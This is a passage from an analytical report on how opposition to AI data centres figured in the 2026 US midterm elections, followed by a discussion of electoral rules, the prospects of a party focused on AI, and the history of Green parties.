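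The most impressive record belongs to Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, whose targets all lost. Their lists total eleven names, but Senator Jon Husted of Ohio is on both, so they targeted ten candidates, nine of them Republicans. Republicans lost heavily that year, so those nine defeats are weak evidence that the spending worked. If each of the nine had a 90% chance of losing anyway, and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 39% of the time. The true chance is higher because a national swing affects every race. Gage rightly warns that the effects of the money and the swing are hard to separate. The tenth target, Jimmy Gomez of California, is a more interesting case. He is a Democrat, so the swing can't explain his defeat, but one race isn't enough to show whether the spending worked.

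### Forty-one measures or forty-seven

The local votes on data centres produced the most lopsided results of the year, though news reports give different totals. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, cites a count of 41 measures by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. Voters passed 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped data centres, while one measure went the industry's way. Lundry (2026), who ran a live tracker on election night, counts 47 measures in *Data Center Doldrums*, 46 of which went against data centres.

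Both counts have the same exception, Harwood, North Dakota, and 13 defeats for proposals to allow building, so the six extra measures must be restrictions that passed. Lundry counts 33 of these and Ballotpedia 27. The extra six are probably among the measures that never mentioned data centres on the ballot, such as a township's vote to adopt zoning. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), published the day after the vote, reports 41 measures and two exceptions, which may reflect an incomplete count. Lundry, Gage and Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, all give the number of states as ten.

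Lundry's figures also show what voters were objecting to:

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether residents want data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| General planning rule that doesn't mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

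The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, set conditions for tax breaks and passed with 87%. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn the rezoning of 546 acres for a data centre, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. Planning rules that might someday block a data centre got much less support. In Harwood, three-quarters of the 430 voters rejected such a rule.

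The votes cover about 260,000 people, well under 1% of midterm voters, and many were held because residents had already organised. Even so, national polls also show opposition. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports large majorities against having a data centre built nearby. Lundry puts the figures in the network's exit poll at 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans.

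It is unclear whether opposition to data centres reflects opposition to AI. Brookings treats data centres as a proxy for wider anxiety about AI and jobs, because they are the part of the technology that people can see. Some evidence supports this view. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, heard people in focus groups call the buildings "soulless" and wonder whether they would be used for surveillance. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, also thinks broader fears of AI influenced how people saw them.

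But local grievances seem to come first. In a late October survey by TrueDot.ai, 23% said higher electricity bills were their main worry about data centres, while 15% named AI's harms and 15% named strain on the power grid. Stockton University found New Jersey voters evenly split on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in the state and 65% opposed them in their own town. If people were objecting to AI itself, distance shouldn't matter that much. Residents of Monterey Park, California, who voted for a ban in June, complained of noise, air pollution and electricity rates, according to Governing. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) reports that in April two-thirds of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed a requirement for public approval of large tax-financing districts, which data-centre developers also use.

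### How many votes moved

The year's most quoted figure on AI came from the NBC News exit poll, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined AI with data centres, a voter angry about her power bill and one afraid of losing his job to a chatbot could give the same answer. Reason magazine describes it as a question about AI data centres. If that is right, the figure would be an even poorer guide to opinion on AI.

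Voters could also call as many things crucial or major as they liked. In the same poll 90% chose government corruption, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. Questions that forced people to rank issues, or let them say first that data centres hadn't mattered, gave much smaller numbers:

| Poll | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centres as a factor in the vote | 56% crucial or major |
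| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres as a factor | about 25% crucial |
| TrueDot.ai, first half of sample | How much candidates' positions on data centres influenced the vote | 57% a lot or some |
| TrueDot.ai, second half of sample | Whether they influenced it at all, then how much | 33% influenced |
| TrueDot.ai | Most important issue in the vote | 3% data centres |
| Cygnal | What drove the vote | 1% AI |

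TrueDot.ai randomly assigned people to the two halves of its survey, so the comparison is a proper experiment, and changing the question lowered the result by 24 points. OpenAI paid for that survey and Cygnal is Buchanan's Republican firm, so both had reasons to want a low number. But an NBC poll in October also found that only 3% named AI data centres as the country's most important issue. Reason replies that nobody would have named them in 2024, and that some of the voters who chose the cost of living were thinking of their electricity bills. This is fair, though it makes data centres part of an older argument about prices.

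CBS News found that most opponents of data centres backed Democrats. That would be true even if the issue hadn't changed any votes, because 87% of Democrats are opponents and Democrats did very well that year. It is more telling that most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area and still voted overwhelmingly Republican.

Individual races offer some evidence, but it is easy to read too much into them. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. Sherrod Brown beat Husted by about five points in Ohio after calling him "the face of data centers". PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. In Pennsylvania, however, the Democratic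 governor, Josh Shapiro, had courted developers for years, and the Republican Stacy Garrity accused him of rolling out the red carpet for them. Shapiro imposed new limits and won another term.

Reason disputes the idea that data centres won the election, citing an analysis by Dave Vorland in which Democrats who featured them in their advertising did worse than those who didn't. Vorland works for Chamber of Progress, a trade group with technology companies among its partners. Reason suggests that the advertisements no longer set Democrats apart because candidates of both parties had turned against data centres. A simpler explanation is that Democrats used this message in the hardest races. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found advertisements about the power of technology companies in 86% of the closest Senate races and all of the closest races for governor, so Democrats who used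 them would have had narrower wins and more losses whatever effect the advertisements had.

The election also had larger causes. CBS News (2026) concludes that the economic issues that won Trump the 2024 election hurt his party two years later. Data centres probably added to the damage by raising electricity bills, and they may have decided a few close races, but nothing in the polls suggests that they account for 40 seats.

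### Four readings of the result

Saunders's view that AI divides each party internally held up well among candidates. How voters will respond is less clear, and he describes two ways they might. *Issue Evolution*, a 1989 book by Edward Carmines and James Stimson, argues that party leaders took clear positions on race after 1964 and voters followed them. If AI follows that pattern, Republican voters should come round to data centres because Trump defends them. In Saunders's own work with Alan Abramowitz, voters with settled views chose the party that matched them once the leaders had made their differences plain. If that happens with AI, Republicans who distrust the technology companies should start to look elsewhere.

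By November, 62% of Republican voters still opposed a local data centre despite Trump's defence of the industry, but these voters stayed with his party. Judging by the Harris poll in May, his support seems to have improved Republicans' opinion of AI in general, but party cues have to overcome much stronger objections when a data centre would be built nearby.

In *Comments on Kyle Saunders*, Kling argues that Saunders overstates the role of issues, because social identity shapes most people's politics. He applies this even to the economic divide of 1960, saying that Irish, Italian and Jewish Americans in northeastern cities voted Democratic as members of those groups and did not think of themselves as labour against capital. He thinks AI is a salient issue only for the most committed college-educated Democrats, who fear for the value of their degrees, and expects it to join a bundle of causes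 they already share.

The exit polls support Kling's main point, since the Republicans who opposed data centres stayed with their party. But he was too quick to say that most Republicans don't care either way. Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in the local votes, and a 62% majority is hard to reconcile with indifference. Some of the people Kling describes also seem to have moved away from the Republicans. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), a survey of about 80,000 voters, suggests that young voters were less likely to back House Republicans than they had been to back Trump in 2024. Young people have the most to fear from AI in the job market, but they may also have been voting on the cost of living, and the poll can't separate these motives.

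A realignment led by the right looked possible too. Many of the voters whom automation threatens are already Republicans, and Humans First gave them a slogan. Public First tried to build on this by backing Republicans who shared its distrust of technology companies, and nearly all of those in close races lost. Those losses are weak evidence against the strategy, because close races went badly for Republicans of every kind. Primaries are a better test, because the candidates all belong to the same party and a national swing can't favour one over another. Gray's victory in Wyoming is at least one case in which hostility to data centres did not hurt a Republican with Republican voters.

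The last reading is that Democrats are taking ownership of the issue. Tech Oversight, an advocacy group, counted 125 Democratic campaigns with advertisements about technology companies' power, and 28 Republican ones. It had found two such advertisements by Democrats and their allies between 2020 and 2024. A Hart Research survey gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters, according to *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026). *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* (Goldman, 2025) described the pattern in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia a year earlier.

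These claims should be discounted somewhat. Tech Oversight wants Democrats to keep campaigning against technology companies, and its search terms included "surveillance" and "kids online", so many of the advertisements may have had little to do with AI. A climate group commissioned the Hart survey. Voters also trusted Democrats more in general this year, so their 21-point lead on data centres is hard to interpret without knowing their lead on other issues. Still, the direction of the claims is plausible. In Meguid's terms, Democrats adopted the local protesters' position and Trump opposed it, which has left a new party with little to add on data centres. The proposed US party devoted to AI safety would have to start with a different AI issue.

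### Telling a wedge from a realignment

If AI is only a wedge issue, rivals will copy the popular position or the grievance will fade, and the voters who switched parties will gradually return. In a realignment, they would stay with their new party. A wedge issue and a realignment looked the same in November 2026 because nearly everything moved towards the Democrats at once.

The first useful evidence will come when the national swing reverses. Suppose, to invent some figures, that towns with a fight over a data centre moved nine points towards the Democrats in 2026 while otherwise similar towns moved six. If the two groups then swing back by nine and six points respectively, the extra three points were a protest. If the first group keeps those three points through two or three elections, its politics have changed. Comparing junior programmers or illustrators with people of the same age and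 education in safer work would be a better test of an AI realignment, because opposition to a local data centre would not explain the difference.

Electricity prices offer another way to test whether opposition to data centres is about AI. If the companies keep their pledge to Trump and bills stop rising, opposition should fall wherever it was about money. If it stays at 60% or 70%, Brookings was right to see data centres as a stand-in for AI. Polling the same Republicans over several years, instead of new ones each time, would also show how many of those who oppose data centres and voted Republican in 2026 leave the party, and whether they give AI as a reason before a pollster suggests it.

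Kling predicts that anyone who speaks up for AI at the 2028 Democratic convention will be booed, while Republican delegates will listen politely to either side. Saunders expects trouble among Republicans, because Vance would have to hold technology investors and populists together. If both nominees promise to make AI companies pay their way, AI will have become a valence issue. If they take opposite sides, most voters will probably follow their own party's nominee. A realignment would need a sizeable group to change parties over AI, and most of the Republicans who voted against data centres in 2026 did not do so when they had the chance.

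## How electoral systems let new parties in or keep them out

In most districts, Republicans who opposed data centres in 2026 could turn to only one other party with a real chance of winning. Dutch voters had more choice in October 2025, when fifteen parties won seats in the 150-seat lower house. Much of this difference comes from the rules that turn votes into seats.

Under plurality rule, which Britain uses for the House of Commons and most American states use for Congress, each district elects one member. The candidate with the most votes wins, even with far less than half of them. Under proportional representation, each district elects several members, and parties win seats roughly in line with their votes. How closely seats match votes depends on the district magnitude (M), the number of seats a district fills, and on any legal threshold, the vote share a party must reach by law to win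 seats.

Mixed systems give each voter one vote for a local candidate and another for a party list. In Germany the list votes decide how many seats each party gets in total, so the result is close to proportional. In Japan the local seats and the list seats are separate, and a small party can expect little more than its share of the list seats. Team Mirai, whose founder is an AI engineer, entered the Japanese parliament through list seats in 2025. A new party usually has to compete under the existing system, because countries seem to be strongly attached to their own type of electoral system, as Lijphart observes in *Patterns of Democracy* (2012).

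### Duverger's two effects

The French political scientist Maurice Duverger argued in 1946 that plurality rule tends to produce two parties and proportional representation many. In *Factors in a Two-Party and Multiparty System* (1972), he imagines a district with 100,000 moderate voters and 80,000 communists. If the moderates split into two parties and one of them gets more than 20,000 votes, the other has fewer than 80,000 and the communist candidate can win. The moderates therefore have a strong reason to unite. If they don't, two effects gradually weaken the smaller moderate party.

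The mechanical effect is how the rules turn votes into seats. In 1964 the British Liberals won 11.2% of the vote and 1.4% of the seats. The psychological effect comes from people anticipating this. Voters abandon a party that can't win in their district and choose between the two that can. Donors and ambitious politicians make the same calculation, often before the campaign starts.

Under proportional representation, a party can split with little loss of seats overall. If a conservative party with six million votes and 300 seats broke into three equal parts, each would get about 100 seats. Two-round voting, as in French parliamentary elections, also leaves room for small parties, because they can see how much support they have in the first round and make alliances before the second.

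The mechanical effect is much easier to see in election results than the psychological one. The Electoral Reform Society's *Duvager's law* reports that the two largest German parties won 88% of the local seats with 55% of the vote, which matches the 2021 election. Almost half the voters therefore backed local candidates from parties that won very few of these seats. But Germans have less reason than Britons to vote tactically, because their list vote decides each party's total. The society campaigns against plurality rule, but it is plainly right that many people in Britain also vote for parties with no chance of winning locally.

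### One more competitor than seats

The American political scientist Gary Cox extended Duverger's argument to districts with any number of seats. His *Electoral Rules and Electoral Coordination* sets out two versions of what he calls the M+1 rule. In a race for M seats, no more than M+1 serious competitors tend to enter, and if more do, votes tend to concentrate on at most M+1 of them.

In a five-seat district where each voter chooses one candidate, the top four candidates are safe if everyone has a good idea of the likely order of finish. The only real contest is for the fifth seat, between the candidates expected to finish fifth and sixth. A candidate expected to finish seventh has almost no hope, so donors and voters support other candidates. That leaves six serious competitors. With one seat, the same reasoning leaves two, which is Duverger's result.

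Japan used districts of mostly three to five seats from 1947 to 1993, and the number of serious candidates moved slowly towards one more than the number of seats (M+1). At first the ruling Liberal Democrats often ran too many candidates and split their own vote, a problem known as *tomodaore* ("falling down together").

The rule depends on people knowing who is likely to win and caring mostly about the current election. In Papua New Guinea, where nobody could be sure who the leading candidates were, an average of almost 14 people stood for each single seat in 1987. A new party can also ignore the rule if its founders are willing to lose for several elections. Cox (1997), in *Some concluding comments on strategic voting*, stresses that strategic voting sets only an upper limit, M+1, on the number of competitors. Malta's five-seat districts have room for six, but two parties have won nearly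 all the seats since the 1960s.

### How many votes a seat takes

Many proportional systems use the D'Hondt method, which divides each party's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on and gives the seats to the parties with the highest results. Cox gives the example of Chile, which had two-seat districts at the time. If a united left had 60% of the vote and a united right had 40%, the left's results were 60 and 30 and the right's were 40 and 20, so each side won a seat. If the right split into two lists of 20% each, the left's 60 and 30 were the two highest results, so it won both seats.

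Under D'Hondt, a party with more than 1/(M+1) of the votes in a district with M seats is certain to win a seat. If a party with V votes won nothing, each winning party must have at least V votes for every seat it won, so the winning parties together must have at least M × V votes. Adding the losing party's votes brings the total to at least (M+1) × V. But if V is more than 1/(M+1) of all the votes, that total is greater than the number of votes in the district, which is impossible.

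A party can often win a seat with less than the vote share that guarantees one, because its opponents rarely divide their votes in the way that hurts it most. Political scientists therefore use an effective threshold, the vote share at which a party can expect to start winning seats. Taagepera (1998), in *Effective Magnitude and Effective Threshold*, recommends 75%/(M+1), where M is the number of seats in the district. This is halfway between 100%/(M+1), which guarantees a seat under D'Hondt, and 50%/(M+1), which is about the lowest share that wins one in practice under the usual proportional methods.

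| Seats in the district (M) | Share that guarantees a seat under D'Hondt | Effective threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 20% | 15% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| 96 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 150 | 0.7% | 0.5% |

Taagepera checked the figure for single-seat districts against the British election of 1983. As many candidates won with less than about 39% of the vote as lost with more. In England, only 10 of the 59 candidates with 36% to 38% won. In the 1970 US House elections, the equivalent share was 49.6%, because hardly anyone voted for third parties and the winner normally needed half.

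These thresholds apply within one district. Trinity College Dublin's *Effective threshold in electoral systems* describes applying them to a whole country as a common mistake, since a party with 15% of the national vote would win some seats in a country with a hundred four-seat districts. Taagepera's *Nationwide threshold of representation* (2002) derives a national threshold from the worst and best cases. If a party's votes are spread evenly, it needs the full district threshold nationally. If all its votes are in one district, it needs only that threshold divided by the number of districts, E. The national threshold is the geometric mean of the two, 75%/((M+1) × √E).

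The formula estimates the vote share at which a party has an even chance of winning one seat, assuming its support is geographically concentrated to a typical degree. It gives 1.5% for Britain's 650 single-seat constituencies, where the worst case is 37.5% and the best is 0.06%, and 1.8% for the 435 districts of the US House. These estimates are not far from the thresholds observed in practice. *Empirical Threshold of Representation* (Taagepera, 1989) found a median of 1.0% across 23 electoral systems, with a range from 0.1% to 8%.

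### A party on AI with 4% of the vote

Suppose a party focused on AI wins 4% of the vote, either spread evenly across all districts or all in a tenth of them, where it averages 40%. The table uses the Dutch rules of 2025, the German rules of 2024 and 2025, and the usual rules elsewhere, and assumes equal turnout across districts.

| Chamber | Seats | Threshold | Seats if the 4% is evenly spread | Seats if it is concentrated |
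|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch House of Representatives | 150 | One full quota, 0.67% | 6 | 6 |
| Swedish Riksdag | 349 | 4%, or 12% in one constituency | 14 | 14 |
| German Bundestag | 630 | 5%, or three constituency wins | 0 | 25–30 |
| German seats in the European Parliament | 96 | None | 4 | 4 |
| British House of Commons | 650 | Plurality in each constituency | 0 | About 33, at most 65 |
| US House of Representatives | 435 | Plurality in most districts | 0 | 0–43 |

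The Dutch case is the simplest. The October 2025 election had 10,571,990 valid votes, or about 70,480 for each of the 150 seats. A party with 4% would have had about 422,900 votes, enough for six seats, wherever its voters lived.

Sweden allocates seats almost as proportionally, but only among parties that reach the legal threshold. In 2022 the Liberals won 16 seats with 4.61% of the vote (Swedish Election Authority, *2022 Swedish election results*, 2026). The AI party would get 14 seats with 4.0% and probably none with 3.9%, unless it won 12% in one constituency. Taagepera points out that a legal threshold excludes small parties abruptly, whereas small districts reduce their share of seats gradually. Under a national 5% threshold, a party with 4.5% of the vote gets nothing and one with 5.5% gets its full share. In 14-seat districts, which have a similar effective threshold, each would get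 about 2.5% of the seats.

In Germany's February 2025 election, the BSW, a party barely a year old that combined left-wing economics with opposition to immigration, narrowly missed the 5% threshold with 4.98% of the vote and won no seats. A party below 5% can still share in the list seats if its candidates come first in at least three constituencies. A party with 40% of the vote in 30 constituencies would very probably manage this. With about 4% of the national vote, it would get about 25 of the 630 seats, plus a few more because votes for excluded parties are left out of the seat calculation.

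The same German voters could send four members to the European Parliament, because Germany applied no legal threshold in the 2024 European election. A 2018 EU decision would require Germany to set a threshold of at least 2%, which the AI party would still clear. In France, which has 81 seats and a 5% threshold, the party would win no seats with the same share of the vote.

A party with 4% of the vote in every district would win no seats in Britain or the United States. Concentrating those votes would help it much more in Britain. With 40% in each of 65 constituencies, it might win about half of them, because 40% is just above the share at which Taagepera found candidates as likely to win as to lose. It would win more if its opponents split the remaining vote evenly. In an American district where nearly everyone else voted for the same opponent, 40% would lose. To be sure of winning, the party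 would need just over 50% in each district, and its 4% would be enough for about 34 districts.

Worry about AI is fairly evenly spread across parties and education groups in the United States. If it is also evenly spread across places, that is the worst distribution for a new party trying to win seats under plurality rule. Opposition to particular data centres is geographically concentrated, but it is strongest in towns, which are usually much smaller than a congressional district.

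### The decision to found a party

In Cox's account of party entry, which later researchers borrowed, politicians should found a party when the chance of success multiplied by the benefit is greater than the cost. For example, if they think they have a one-in-ten chance of winning seats they value at £5 million, they should be willing to spend up to £500,000.

In Britain, each candidate for the House of Commons must pay a £500 deposit, which they lose if they win less than 5% of the vote. An AI party standing in all 650 constituencies would have to put down £325,000, and would lose it all if it won 4% in each. Bischoff (2011), in *New Parties in Advanced Democracies*, estimates that a party needed 1.6 million signatures to run in every district in the United States in 2000, compared with about 20,000 in Denmark.

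Hug (2001), in *Altering Party Systems*, models party formation as a bargain between an established party and a group that might leave or compete with it. The group asks for a policy, and the established party must decide whether to agree without knowing how strong the group is. A new party forms when the established party refuses and the group carries out its threat to leave or compete. Using data from 22 democracies, Hug concludes that new or neglected issues drive party formation, and that institutions partly determine whether those issues produce a new party.

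*Party system change* (Tavits, 2006) tested how the difficulty of entry, the benefits and the chances of success affect the formation of new parties, using elections in 22 rich democracies between 1960 and 2002. New parties were more frequent where it was easy to enter elections and where the existing parties had short electoral histories, which makes their voters easier to attract. They were also more frequent where corporatism was weak. Under corporatism, unions and employers' organisations help governments to make policy, so a seat in parliament brings less influence. If unions in a corporatist country were already negotiating rules on AI at work, workers worried about AI would have less reason to found a party. Bischoff, however, found no significant effect of corporatism, and suggests that established parties in corporatist countries may have more resources because of their ties to unions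 and employers.

Researchers disagree even more about individual rules. The table draws on Bischoff's review of earlier work, her analysis of 21 countries, and Zons's (2015) *The influence of programmatic diversity on the formation of new political parties*, which covers 232 elections.

| Rule | Hug | Tavits | Zons | Bischoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits and fees | No clear effect | Fewer new parties | Fewer new parties, no effect on splits | Fewer, because of a few extreme cases |
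| Signatures | No clear effect | More new parties | More new parties | Fewer, because of the United States |
| Public funding | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Larger districts or lower thresholds | Fewer new parties | More new parties | New parties more likely | No reliable effect |

The results conflict partly because researchers count new parties differently. In New Zealand between 1950 and 1972, 20 new parties put up candidates, but 16 ran in only one district. Hug lists five new parties for the same period. Bischoff therefore counted only parties that ran in at least a quarter, half or three-quarters of the districts. With her counts, deposits deterred new parties, but the effect disappeared when she left out Japan and 1950–70 Britain, where deposits were very high. Ordinary deposits probably don't stop many serious founders, though very high ones might. She also found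 that free television time for every party encouraged entry, which makes sense because new parties are often little known.

New parties lack money, but many countries give public funding only to parties that have already won a certain share of the vote, so it arrives after the riskiest election. This may explain why public funding has no effect. Zons suggests that such rules could even favour established parties.

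Surprisingly, higher signature requirements go with more new parties. Tavits suggests this may be because founders learn how much support they have by collecting names. The result may also just reflect which countries require signatures.

Laws on parties matter more for winning seats than for getting onto the ballot. *Breaking the Cartel* (van Biezen and Rashkova, 2011) studied 20 European countries with special laws on parties. Heavier regulation did not clearly deter people from forming parties, but fewer new parties won seats where regulation was heavier. Neither this paper nor a later version, *Deterring new party entry*, found an effect of public funding.

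Zons also supports Hug's emphasis on neglected issues. He counted how many topics on a fixed list no party had mentioned in its manifesto, and found that a country one standard deviation higher on this measure could expect 28% more genuinely new parties at the next election. AI in general wouldn't count as neglected in Europe, since parties there already write about it. Preventing an AI catastrophe might, although the topics on Zons's list are far too broad for it to appear as one of them.

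### Influence without seats

A group that can't win seats as a party can work inside a party that does. Cox expects this to happen where established parties have open nominations and the electoral threshold is high, and the United States has both. Suppose 300,000 people vote in November in a district that one party always wins, and 60,000 vote in that party's primary. Four per cent of the November voters is 12,000 people, which would be 20% of the primary vote if they were all eligible and turned up. That isn't enough to win a two-way race, but it could come close in a crowded one. Lasher won his primary in Manhattan with 39%.

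Fusion ballots let two parties nominate the same candidate, who appears on the ballot under each party's name. New York allows this, but most states don't. If a Democrat won 47% on the Democratic line and 4% on an AI party's line against a Republican with 49%, everyone could see that the Democrat would have lost without the AI party's votes. The party could then ask for something in return for its next nomination. Its voters would not have to risk helping the Republican, so fusion largely removes Duverger's psychological effect.

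Referendums let voters decide policy without going through parties. In Switzerland, 100,000 signatures within 18 months force a national vote on a change to the constitution. About 2.6 million people voted in the 2023 parliamentary election, so 100,000 is roughly the number of voters a party with 4% would have had. Most American votes on data centres in 2026 were local ballots of this kind, and their organisers got binding restrictions without electing anyone. But few countries let voters call national referendums, and a local vote can't slow the training of AI models.

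Political scientists call European Parliament elections second-order elections, because they don't decide who governs and voters feel freer to experiment. UKIP came first in Britain's European election in 2014, but won only one seat in the general election a year later. Even short-lived success in European elections brings a party publicity, salaries and staff.

The remaining route is to take votes from a larger party. Under plurality rule, a party with 4% everywhere can decide seats that it has no hope of winning. If three of those points come from Labour and one from the Conservatives, Labour's lead over the Conservatives shrinks by two points in each constituency, and Labour loses any seat where it led by less than that. Labour then has a reason to copy the AI party's policy, as Meguid's model predicts. But carrying out the threat also hurts the AI party's supporters, because the larger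 party that they like less wins. Cox notes that a faction may still accept early defeats to show that it is willing to fight, in the hope that its rival gives way.

### Demand that the rules can't create

Duverger compared plurality rule to a brake on new parties and an accelerator for the decline of weak ones, whereas proportional representation "passively registers" new parties as they appear. He did not think that electoral systems produce parties by themselves. Denmark's low threshold, for example, did not help the Danish Greens once another party had taken up their issue.

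Tiemann (2015) studied almost 18,000 electoral districts in 15 West European countries and found that the number of seats in a district limited the number of competitors only where more social groups wanted representation than the district had room for. Lowering a threshold would therefore do little for an AI party if few people wanted to vote for one.

Strong demand for a new party can also overcome plurality rule. The Liberals were one of Britain's two main parties before the First World War, but by 1935 they had almost disappeared and Labour had taken their place. Plurality rule slowed Labour at first, then helped it once it had passed the Liberals. A new party also doesn't have to overtake both large parties everywhere. Between 1957 and 1977, India's single-member districts averaged 2.6 effective parties (a count that gives large parties more weight), but the country as a whole had 4.2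 because different parties were strong in different places.

Canada's 1993 election shows how much a party's seat count can depend on where its votes are. The Reform Party, then six years old, won 18.7% of the vote and 52 seats, nearly all of them in the west. The governing Progressive Conservatives won 16%, spread across the country, and kept two seats.

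## Green parties: from protest movement to lasting party family

Green parties are a closer precedent for a party about AI than Canada's Reform Party, because many of them grew out of worry about a new technology, while Reform drew on a regional grievance much older than the party. No country had a green party in 1970, but by 1999 Greens had joined the national governments of Finland, Italy, France, Germany and Belgium.

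### From a building site to the Bundestag

In February 1975 winegrowers, students and other local people occupied the site of a planned nuclear power station at Wyhl, in the south-western German state of Baden-Württemberg. The plant was never built. Protests against other plants followed, but every party in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, supported nuclear power. *Green parties and elections to the European Parliament, 1979–2019* (Rüdig 2019) gives anti-nuclear movements' lack of influence over governments as a major reason why they turned to elections.

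Many activists thought that founding a party meant joining the establishment. From 1977 some of them ran in local and state elections, often as loose lists. The rules for the European election of June 1979 let groups compete nationwide without becoming parties. Petra Kelly, a peace and environmental campaigner, and others brought a wide range of these groups together as "The Greens". They won 3.2% of the vote and no seats, but German law paid campaign money according to votes, and they received 4.8 million marks. The money paid for a national office and permanent staff, and two-thirds of it went to regional branches, which soon began winning seats in state parliaments. The Greens didn't formally become a party until January 1980.

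Hug, Tavits, Zons and Bischoff all found that public funding doesn't lead people to start more parties. In this case, public funding kept a young organisation going after a defeat, an effect that counts of new parties would miss.

| Year | Election | Green vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | European Parliament | 3.2% | No seats, but public money |
| 1980 | Baden-Württemberg | 5.35% | 6 seats |
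| 1980 | Bundestag | 1.5% | No seats |
| 1983 | Bundestag | 5.6% | 28 seats |
| 1987 | Bundestag | 8.3% | 44 seats |
| 1990 | Bundestag, western Germany | 4.8% | No seats in the west |
| 1994 | Bundestag | 7.3% | 49 seats |
| 1998 | Bundestag | 6.7% | 47 seats and a place in government |
| 2021 | Bundestag | 14.8% | Back in government |
| 2025 | Bundestag | 11.6% | 85 seats, in opposition |

The German Greens nearly ended in 1990. While their rivals campaigned on reunification, their posters said that everyone was talking about Germany and the Greens were talking about the weather. They missed the 5% threshold in the west, but their eastern allies won seats because the threshold applied separately in east and west that year. The two groups merged in 1993 and returned to the Bundestag in strength in 1994.

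Holding office was also risky. The German Greens lost voters in every election between 1998 and 2002, while their supporters argued over the terms of the nuclear phase-out and NATO's war against Serbia. Belgium's Flemish Greens joined a government in 1999 and lost all their seats in the national parliament in 2003. In Sweden, the Greens won 5.6% in 1988 and became the first new party to enter parliament in 70 years (Bennulf and Holmberg, 1990, *The Green Breakthrough in Sweden*). They dropped out in 1991 and came back in 1994. All three parties recovered from results that would have ended most protest parties, so they must have had voters who saw them as more than a way to protest.

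### Who kept voting Green

Kitschelt (1988), in *Left-Libertarian Parties*, found that new ecology or left-socialist parties had appeared in about half of the advanced Western democracies since the 1960s. He called them left-libertarian because they combined the left's concern for equality with a demand for personal freedom and a direct say in decisions. Their voters were younger and more educated than average, and many worked in schools, hospitals and social services. Rich countries were more favourable to these parties, and Kitschelt found little evidence that they did best in countries in crisis, as they should have if they were a protest against hard times. He concluded that the parties came from a new cleavage and would outlast the protests.

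The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart offered a reason why more such voters might appear over time. He argued that people who grow up in peace and prosperity take income and order for granted and care more about free expression, participation and the quality of life, values he called postmaterialist. Because people form their values when young, the share of postmaterialists should rise as secure generations replace older ones. The growth of universities and public services also enlarged the group that gave the Greens most of their support.

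Value change explains who votes Green better than it explains where Greens succeed. Kitschelt notes that West Germany scored lower on postmaterialism than France or Britain in the late 1970s, although its Green party became much stronger. High inflation makes people more likely to choose materialist answers in surveys, and Kitschelt suspected that the link between a country's score and its left-libertarian vote would disappear after controlling for inflation.

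Kitschelt put more weight on political opportunity, such as whether the established left was in power and disappointing its own supporters. Redding and Viterna (1999), in *Political Demands, Political Opportunities*, likewise found that a strong left and proportional representation tended to help green parties in combination. When social democrats govern, voters to their left can't look to them for opposition, and proportional representation makes a vote for a smaller party less likely to be wasted. A party worried about AI would presumably have its best chance under proportional representation and a social democratic government that was promoting AI.

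In *Liberty, Authority and the New Politics*, Duch and Strom repeated Kitschelt's analysis of the new line of conflict and questioned both his measures and his results. His broader claim that party politics was reorganising around left-libertarian and right-authoritarian poles is therefore less certain than his description of the parties' voters, which later research on education has largely supported.

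The Greens' programme also reached well beyond pollution. In West Germany it took in the peace movement, feminism, minority rights and the remains of the student left, so supporters had reasons to stay when the environment got less news coverage. In Eastern Europe, Greens played a strong part in the fall of communism. Many were scientists and engineers whose expertise was the environment, and they often did not share the western parties' libertarian left-wing outlook. Rüdig describes most of the eastern parties disappearing soon after the transition. Economic hardship in the 1990s was a large part of the reason, so their disappearance doesn't establish that a narrow programme was fatal. The Latvian Greens, who allied with a farmers' party, survived and supplied a prime minister in 2004.

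A broad programme didn't make voters trust the Greens on every issue. Before Baden-Württemberg's 2011 election, 69% of people there thought the party was competent on the environment, but only 6% named it the most competent party on the economy.

### One side of a cleavage, then the other

The Greens only partly meet the three-part test. They have a social base, since Hooghe and Marks found graduates heavily over-represented among the voters of GAL parties. They also share an outlook, although the environment is only one part of the GAL/TAN cleavage that Crulli and Emanuele identified. Organisation is their weakest element. The German party has a youth wing and a large foundation, and had about 166,000 members in early 2025, or roughly one for every 35 of its voters, but it has nothing comparable to the unions and newspapers around the Norwegian Labour Party. The Greens are best described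 as the party of one side of a broader cultural cleavage. Concern for the environment gave them their start but doesn't seem to have produced a cleavage on its own.

The opposing side took much longer to organise around the environment. Many people who want a cleaner environment object to paying for it. Arend, Ellger and Valentim (2025) argue in *Green Party Entry and Conservative Backlash* that the Greens' arrival provoked a reaction among German voters, as the success of radical right parties has elsewhere. From 2016 the radical right Alternative for Germany campaigned as the only party against the country's climate policies. Its vote then rose more in counties where a larger share of people worked in polluting industries.

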